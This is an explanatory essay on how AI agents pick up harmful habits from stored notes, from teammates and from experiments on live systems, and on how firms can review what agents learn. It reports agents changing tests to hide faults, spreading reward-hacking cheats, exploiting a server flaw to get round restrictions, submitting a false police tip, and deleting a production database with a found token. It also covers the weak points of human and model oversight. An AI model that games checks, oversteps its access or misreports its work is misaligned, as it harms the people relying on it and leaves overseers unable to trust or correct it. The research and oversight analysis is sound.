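An agent's notes can make it less careful even when each note seems harmless. Shao and colleagues let a coding agent based on Qwen3-Coder-480B collect strategies from three rounds of ordinary software repairs. Adding these strategies to its prompt cut its refusal rate for harmful code requests from 99.4% to 54.4%, with no change to the model's weights. A reminder that the strategies were "for reference only" raised the rate to just 66.9%.

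The change can also be sudden. Shao and colleagues tested an agent every ten rounds in a 100-round simulation of customer service. Its behaviour was stable until round 60, when it began to do much worse, so early checks would have found nothing wrong. The logs showed that it had recently received a high rating after granting an unreasonable refund, and had concluded that refunds earn high ratings.

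Later experiments by Liang and colleagues show a similar effect in newer models. Agents repaired outdated software tests, where the program was right and the test was wrong, and kept notes such as "when a test disagrees, update the test". The researchers then gave them 50 new cases in which the test was right and the program had a fault, such as giving administrator rights to an unknown user. After ten repair sessions, Claude Sonnet 5 hid the fault by changing the test in 82% of attempts, compared with 3% without notes. After just one session, the figure was 54%.

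In the accounts office, an agent that has dismissed ten outdated warnings about duplicate payments might dismiss the eleventh, which is real.

Using a stronger model doesn't necessarily help. Liang and colleagues also ran ImpossibleBench, a set of coding tasks that an agent can pass only by breaking the specification. Notes from the repair sessions raised Claude Opus 4.8's cheating rate from 29% to 74%, but Sonnet 4.6's by only 4 points. The rate for Claude Fable 5, the strongest model in the study, went from 18% to 19%. A firm would have to test its own model with its own notes to know which result to expect.

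### Habits from other agents

Agents that share their work can also learn bad habits from each other. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments on this with 20,111 agents. Reward hacking means getting a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. The agents received programming problems from ImpossibleBench in which one test was wrong, so no correct program could pass. Their instructions forbade tricks to get past the tests and told them to report any task they couldn't complete.

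Working alone, 7% of agents cheated. In teams, agents could read a file of their teammates' earlier submissions, each labelled "accepted" or "rejected" by an automatic check. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. One example was often enough, as a separate experiment with three models showed:

| Model | No accepted cheats in the file | One | Three |
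|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

Luna's high starting rate probably comes from a sentence in the team instructions saying that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. In another experiment, that sentence alone led 30 of 68 agents to cheat.

Catching the cheat didn't fully stop it from spreading. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that then saw a cheat also cheated. Vaid suggests that agents treat the label "accepted" as permission and learn a working method from the code, so a rejection removes the permission but leaves the method in the file.

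Warnings from honest agents worked better if they came early. When one of six teammates had cheated and the file had no labels, 61 of 80 agents cheated. One warning in the team chat cut that number to 12, and two warnings cut it to 2. But once the system had accepted a cheat, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

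The model makes a large difference here too. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

It is less clear how far such habits spread through written notes, which matters more for an agent that starts work from another's memory. Among new agents given only the notes of an agent that had seen an accepted cheat, 39% cheated on the next problem, compared with 32% when the first agent had seen an empty file. The notes therefore passed on little of the habit. In Liang and colleagues' tests, notes did pass a habit on to new sessions, perhaps because the habit was written as a procedure.

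Vaid's experiments covered only programming, and most began with a cheat the researcher had planted. But the accounts office's records contain something similar, because the software accepted the haulier's eleven invoices even though they broke the written rule.

### Trying things out on real systems

An agent sometimes has to experiment to find out how a system works, and experiments on a live system have real effects. Anthropic described several examples in an October 2026 report, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. They come from the company's own tests and internal work, and none involved a customer's agent learning its job.

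Anthropic calls most of this behaviour "persistence", meaning Claude worked around a restriction when it couldn't complete a task as given. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* describes the main cases. When a university's public analysis tool returned an error, Claude Mythos Preview found a security flaw in the server and used it to finish the calculations. An unreleased model submitted a real government form after its practice copy failed to load or the model closed it by accident. Claude Haiku 4.5 was told to stop before the final submission of a form, but it submitted several times because it expected another confirmation page.

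An agent learning to use the accounting package could easily repeat Haiku's mistake, because "Submit" opens a confirmation page in some packages and sends the money in others.

The case that looked most serious also involved Haiku 4.5, whose job was to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On 18 July it reached a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder and submitted a tip. It claimed to remember someone who matched the description near a street named on the page, but the page didn't describe a suspect. Haiku's instructions prohibited logging in and sharing personal information, but not submitting forms. Based on the transcript, Anthropic thinks the model was producing example content and not trying to deceive anyone.

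The tip went into spam and never reached investigators. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* reports that Anthropic didn't discover the tip until 28 September and told the police on 7 October. The police called the delay "unacceptable". An accounts office that took as long to discover its mistake would have made about 100 wrong payments at a rate of two a day.

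Anthropic has cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can show that its safeguards work. The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards* reports that new detection and blocking tools stopped all the known cases in the company's tests. Anthropic is also fixing training environments that rewarded models for getting around restrictions. An accounts office can take a simpler precaution by letting the agent experiment only on a copy of the accounting package that can't send money.

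### Incidents at work

The best-known workplace incidents of 2026 happened because agents had too much access, not because of something they had learned. On 24 April, a coding agent deleted the production database and backups of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* reports that the deletion took nine seconds and that the agent was Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6. Rental companies lost reservations, and some couldn't find records for people who had come to collect a car. The agent had run into a problem with its login details during a routine task. It then found an access token stored elsewhere and used it to delete the data, according to The Indian Express' *‘No warning, no confirmation’*. The token had no limits on what it could do, and the deletion required no confirmation. A token with narrower rights would have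 prevented the loss regardless of what the agent believed.

An incident in October also seems to have happened because of what an agent could access. The Tom's Hardware article *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* describes an agent that had access to a production server and reportedly erased a finished season.

No public account from 2026 appears to trace a workplace loss to a false note, an outdated skill or a planted memory, but such losses aren't necessarily rare. They can be harder to notice than a missing database, which is obvious within minutes. A wrong rule about hauliers, for example, produces two payments a day that look ordinary. A firm that finds one of these payments may blame the model or the clerk without reading the agent's notes.

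Nobody appears to have measured how often learned errors occur in real workplaces. *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, by the security company Cyera, collects 188 cases of damage by agents with no attacker involved. These cases don't give a rate, because nobody knows how many agents were at work or how many cases went unreported. The largest search so far, described in The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, looked for models that had reached the open internet because somebody had set up their tests incorrectly, rather than for learned errors. To count learned errors, a firm would need a log that links each wrong payment to the notes the agent had in its prompt at the time.

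## Who checks what an agent has learned?

When the supervisor approves a £6,200 payment to the haulier, her decision covers one invoice, but approving a note that exempts the haulier from second approvals covers every large invoice it sends from then on, including those she never sees. Yet *Always-On Agents* found that systems generally have no check between storing a procedure and relying on it, and that almost none retest a stored procedure before reusing it.

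Approving many of an agent's actions doesn't mean approving the rule it infers from them. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners about their agents' permission requests and surveyed another 115. They warn that repeated approvals may come from tiredness or a deadline, and that software shouldn't treat them as a lasting preference. If the supervisor signs five of the haulier's invoices on a busy Friday, the agent has learned very little about what she would agree to as a general rule, so it has to show her the rule for approval.

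### One lesson under review

Meta uses a review process of this kind for Diviner, an agent that investigates failures in the company's computer systems. As Ghosh, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Diviner*, explain, a program looks for mistakes that Diviner keeps making, drafts a change to its skills, and replays old incidents with and without the change. The owner of the skill then decides whether to accept it. In the accounts office, the haulier's exemption might go through these steps:

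1. The agent saves its note as a proposal and attaches the evidence, which is the eleven invoices and the clerk's explanation.
2. It states the scope: this haulier only, above the current limit, and only while the bank details stay the same.
3. A program runs old invoices through a copy of the accounting package, once with the note and once without, and lists every invoice that the agent treats differently.
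4. The supervisor, who owns the approval rule, sees the proposed change, the evidence and the list. She can approve the note, narrow it or reject it.
5. The software releases the note as version 1 and keeps a backup of the previous notes. From then on, the log records which version the agent used for each invoice.
6. Somebody regularly checks a sample of the payments that the note affects.
7. The note expires in March, when the haulier's contract ends, unless the supervisor renews it. If it proves wrong before then, she restores the backup and uses the log to find the payments that need rechecking.

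The approval in step 4 should not depend on the agent's cooperation. In *Agent Gym* (2026), a system in which experts correct an agent's work, ordinary code prevents any new rule from taking effect until a person has approved it. The code also records who approved the rule, when, and for which cases.

Some of what an agent learns can't be tested. For example, no old invoice can confirm what kind of summaries the finance director prefers. *ESCROW* (2026) keeps advice like this, about 3% of the feedback it received, in a separate store that its automatic revision process can read but not change. The same protection would stop an agent from removing the haulier's exemption during a clean-up.

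Meta's process had completed more than 100 cycles and proposed about 30 new skills when Ghosh and colleagues wrote about it. Owners accepted 90% of the proposals that reached them, which could mean that earlier tests had removed most of the bad ones or that owners were approving almost anything. Skills scored 20% to 40% higher after an update, but the tests covered few incidents and had no control group, and Ghosh and colleagues say the results don't establish that the updates improve later investigations.

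### How many test cases are enough?

Suppose the agent handles 20 test invoices without a mistake. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of *n* clean results in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence is the one that would produce such a clean run only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 20 cases, this gives 13.9%. A handy approximation for larger numbers is 3/*n*.

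| Test cases, all clean | The failure rate could still be | Possible mistakes in 400 large invoices |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14% | 56 |
| 100 | 3% | 12 |
| 300 | 1% | 4 |

One failure among the 300 would raise the bound from 1% to about 1.6%.

The haulier sent only eleven large invoices last year, and the agent used all of them to write the note, so the office has none left to test the exemption itself. If the agent gets one of the haulier's invoices wrong, the supervisor only has to sign it needlessly. The expensive mistake is exempting another supplier's invoice. Suppose the office received 400 large invoices last year, 389 of them from other suppliers. If the agent looked at 80 of those 389 while writing the note, 309 are left for the test. If the agent sends all 309 to the supervisor, the office can be 95% confident that it would wrongly exempt fewer than 1% of such invoices.

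That conclusion holds only if the test cases are independent and come from the same mix as future invoices. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a framework for deciding whether an agent is reliable enough to deploy, states this assumption. An office can easily violate it. Three hundred invoices from the same stationer are closer to one case repeated 300 times than to 300 independent cases. If last year's invoices include only one haulage firm, the test can't show whether the agent confuses it with another. A new model, a lower limit or a new invoice format also makes the old results less relevant.

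Rare cases need separate tests. *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (Tuan and Sanyal, 2026) describes a Vietnamese bank that ran an agent in "shadow mode", on real customers but without acting on its results. The agent processed 27 new customers correctly but missed two matches with a United Nations sanctions list, because a rule for converting Vietnamese names dropped the accents. A simulation then exposed the faulty rule. The accounts office could likewise write a dozen awkward invoices by hand, such as one from the haulier with new bank details. These might reveal a fault that 300 ordinary invoices wouldn't, though they wouldn't help the office estimate a failure rate.

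The cases also stop being held out once somebody uses them to improve the note. *WikiSkill* (2026) keeps a change to a skill only if it improves the score on a fixed set of validation tasks, and otherwise restores the previous version. This prevents obvious damage with little effort, but after many rounds some changes will have passed by luck. Chatrath and colleagues avoid the problem by choosing a set-up on one group of cases, freezing it, and testing it on another.

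Passing the test, however many times, would not show that the exemption is legitimate. Somebody has to supply the correct answers, and if the office takes them from old approvals, an agent that has learned a clerk's bad habit will pass every time.

### Approval fatigue

The simplest policy is to have a person approve everything, but people judge requests poorly when they have many to approve. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers used the company's coding agent and approved or refused each command. Partway through, the researchers replaced one request with a clearly dangerous one. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automatic check by another model blocked 89% of the same commands.

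Anthropic published these results to explain why it was making the automatic check the default, and the testers were working on a practice project where a mistake would have no consequences for them. Careful people protecting their own files would probably do better. But data from real use also suggest that people often approve requests reflexively. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests, although most are presumably harmless.

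The same users reject 39% of the plans that the agent proposes before starting work. Plans resemble lessons in that both come up less often than single commands and affect many later steps. People may therefore review lessons more carefully than payments, as long as lessons stay rare. The comparison isn't conclusive, though, since a user may reject a plan simply because it's bad.

Writing rules in advance doesn't necessarily help people stop an agent from overstepping. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an assistant through a simulated day. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass, went beyond the assigned task. People who decided on each action separately blocked 60% of those seven. People who had first set standing rules for spending,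 sending, deleting and reading private data blocked 40%. They had chosen "ask me" for 81% of their rules, then usually said yes when the assistant asked. People in this group had approved 133 of the 148 unwanted actions that went ahead.

Unclear approval requests make the problem worse. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the request showed a command without making clear what it would do to the files. A request to approve the haulier's note should therefore state what the note would change, for instance that last year it would have let eleven invoices through on one signature, and give their total value.

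*Beneath the Surface* (2026) describes another safeguard against rubber-stamping. Eight experts reviewing changes to an agent first saw the old rule and the evidence, and chose how they would revise the rule before seeing the system's proposal. The supervisor could do the same by deciding what to do about the eleven invoices before reading the agent's note.

### What changes with experience

Anthropic's February study of agent autonomy found that people supervise an agent differently as they get used to it. New users of Claude Code let it run without manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching for trouble.

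This may be only part of the explanation, because people who dislike the agent presumably stop using it before reaching 750 sessions. Salerno and colleagues also found less reassuring reasons why people oversee agents less closely. A third of those who answered their questions on permissions said they had become less careful over time, and one interviewee with a three-hour deadline said they had read nothing.

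Interrupting an agent works when a mistake is visible while the agent is working. A programmer may notice the agent deleting the wrong folder, but nobody watching it process one haulage invoice will see that the rule it is following is too broad. Supervisors therefore also have to check the notes where the agent records its lessons and a sample of its finished work.

### Dividing up the checking

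An office could match the check to the harm that a wrong lesson would do:

| Lesson | Check before use | Check afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| The finance director wants the total first | None | The director sees every summary |
| The haulier's fuel surcharge belongs under freight | Automatic test on past invoices | Random sample |
| The haulier needs only one approval | Test, then approval by the supervisor | Review of every payment that uses the exemption |
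| The agent may change suppliers' bank details | The software refuses to store it | None needed |

This saves the supervisor's attention for the lessons that matter. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer who gets tired and argues that sending more requests to a person can make a system less safe, because the person misses the dangerous ones among the rest. The paper didn't test this on people, but the result fits what happened to Anthropic's testers.

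The sorting is the weak point, because an agent that decides which row a lesson belongs in can file an exemption under preferences, where nobody will look at it. A second model may not sort much better. Yan also built a classifier that sorts software tools by their consequences, and simulated a rule against each kind of action. The classifier let through 14% of the tools that the rule should have stopped. Ordinary code is safer where the categories are clear. For instance, it can send every lesson that mentions approvals, limits or bank details to the supervisor.

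For low-risk lessons, automatic tests and spot checks may be enough. Suppose the agent learns a wrong cost code that affects two of the office's 40 invoices a day, and somebody checks a random 10% of all invoices. On average, the office will make ten mistakes, about a week's worth, before one turns up in the sample. The chance of catching at least one within 15 working days is 96% (1 − 0.9³⁰), if the checker recognises the error. That delay is acceptable for a cost code but not for a payment the firm can't get back.

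A model can also review another agent's proposals without tiring, and in Anthropic's experiment it did far better than the testers. The results on real cases were less impressive. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an earlier version of the reviewer that missed 17% of 52 actions in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted, while blocking only 0.4% of routine actions. The reviewer saw the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so that those explanations couldn't lead it to a bad decision.

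In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer detected the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had consented. It might, for example, treat approval of one action as approval of a similar one. The hard question for the haulier is also how far the supervisor's consent extends. A model reviewer could check that a note cites real evidence and doesn't contradict the written policy, but the supervisor should still decide on the exemption.

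Firms can relax these checks as an agent proves reliable. Tuan and Sanyal define four levels of autonomy. At the lowest, the agent only suggests actions. At the second, it proposes a plan for approval. At the third, it acts within limits and asks when unsure, and at the highest, it acts and reports afterwards. Each level requires more test cases and a higher pass mark than the one below. The resulting certificate applies to one version of the agent, so changing its model or a skill would mean testing it again.

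Agents with similar accuracy can need different amounts of human review. Chatrath and colleagues tested agents on 750 questions about hospital patients' records. GPT-5.4 was right 72.8% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 72.5%. To meet a target of 76%, clinicians had to review 39.2% of GPT-5.4's cases and 29.6% of Sonnet 5's. Presumably Sonnet's stated confidence was a better guide to which answers were wrong. An accounts office would need a much higher target than 76%, and probably more review.

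Relaxing the checks also leaves the firm with less information about the agent's mistakes. In *Trace2Policy* (2026), human auditors at first reviewed every case, and their corrections showed which rules needed changing. The paper suggests that cases where the agent is confident could gradually skip this review. If they all did, the firm would no longer find out when the agent was confident but wrong, so a person should keep reviewing a random sample of these cases, however well the agent is doing.

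### Who answers for a lesson?

When several agents use the same lesson, each can assume that another has checked it. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) studied this by giving the same jobs to a single agent and to teams. In one job, the agents had to write software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The instructions asked them to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient, but it was impossible to meet both targets. A team consisted of a project manager and eight programmers, all of them agents running on the same model.

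With Claude Mythos Preview, the team's software had a sepsis detection rate about 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, but only 1 to 5 points for two less capable models. On a second job, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points. A firm therefore can't use tests of one agent or one task to predict how a team will behave.

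Srinivasan and colleagues had a model read the transcripts of the work. In the sepsis task, teams were less likely to test the finished software on real data, to discover that it missed patients, and to fix the problem once they had discovered it. In the statistical analysis, these differences accounted for 84% of the gap. The link was weaker in the news task.

They then tried several remedies. Group chat helped somewhat with two models on the sepsis task but wasn't reliable. Having agents review each other's work didn't reliably help either, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. Telling every programmer that they were personally responsible for safety didn't close the gap on the sepsis task. Naming one agent as safety lead, with the power to change any file, worked better. The most reliable arrangement combined a safety lead with a written safety specification from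 the project manager. The specification didn't make agents test more, but it seems to have made their decisions more cautious.

The study covered only Claude models, and the conflicting goals were deliberate, so the size of the gap in ordinary office work is unknown. The study is still relevant to the common proposal to give each agent a human manager, as Microsoft does. Unlike an agent, a human manager can lose a job or face an auditor, but assigning one to each agent may reproduce the same problem among the managers. If the purchasing agent's manager and the accounts agent's manager each oversee only their own agent, neither may check whether an order and a payment, taken together, were properly approved.

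Waiting for agents to report problems is also risky. In one of the arrangements that failed on the sepsis task, the programmers had to refer any safety concern to the project manager for a decision, but agents that don't test have few concerns to refer. A human manager who relies on an agent to report its own mistakes would probably hear about too few of them, though Srinivasan and colleagues didn't test human managers.

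The accounts office would do better to give each rule an owner as well as each agent a manager. The supervisor would own the rule on second approvals for every agent that applies it, and could change any agent's notes about it. She would also write a short specification, for example that no payment above the limit goes out on one approval unless the supplier is on her list. An agent could do the routine testing for her. The firm remains answerable to outsiders in any case. The Vietnamese bank, not the company that supplied its agent, was legally liable for the missed sanctions matches.

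### Does review bring back the manual setup?

If a person has to check everything an agent learns, the firm may seem to be doing the setup work that the agent was supposed to spare it. IBM's system produced 191 guidelines from 147 practice tasks. Reviewing them at five minutes each would take about 16 hours, and there would be more to review every week.

Some evidence supports the usual reply that reviewing a draft takes less time than writing one. *A Chain-of-Thought Prompt Engineering Framework for Automated Technical Specification Generation* (2026) reports that 15 specifications for connecting company systems took 300 person-hours with AI drafts, compared with 793 without. The 300 hours exclude the time spent building the prompts and examples, and four of the 15 figures for work without AI drafts were estimates. In *Developing Models of Procedural Skills using an AI-assisted Text-to-Model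 Approach* (2026), experts spent 50% to 70% less time describing 23 skills for a university course when they revised a model's drafts, even with at least two reviews of each.

The quality of a draft greatly affects how long people expect to spend rewriting it. In *EnterpriseVal* (2026), the owners of ten company procedures estimated that rewriting them would take 27.4 hours per document by hand, 10.6 hours starting from one system's drafts, and 2.9 hours starting from drafts by an improved version of that system, which covered seven of the documents. These are estimates of future work, not measured times.

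All three studies concern long documents, where there is a lot of writing to save. The haulier's exemption is two lines, which the supervisor could type faster than she could review the evidence. The agent saves her the work of discovering that the exemption exists, since nobody setting up the agent by hand would have known to ask. She still saves that work when she reviews what the agent learned, and sorting lessons by risk means she doesn't have to review most of the 191 guidelines.

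Saving time is also of little use if the reviewer misses errors. *EnterpriseVal* proposes measuring how often reviewers miss them by planting faults in the documents they receive. The accounts office could do the same by occasionally adding a false lesson to the supervisor's queue, such as an exemption for the stationer, which the software would discard whatever she decided. If she approves it, she is probably getting too many requests.
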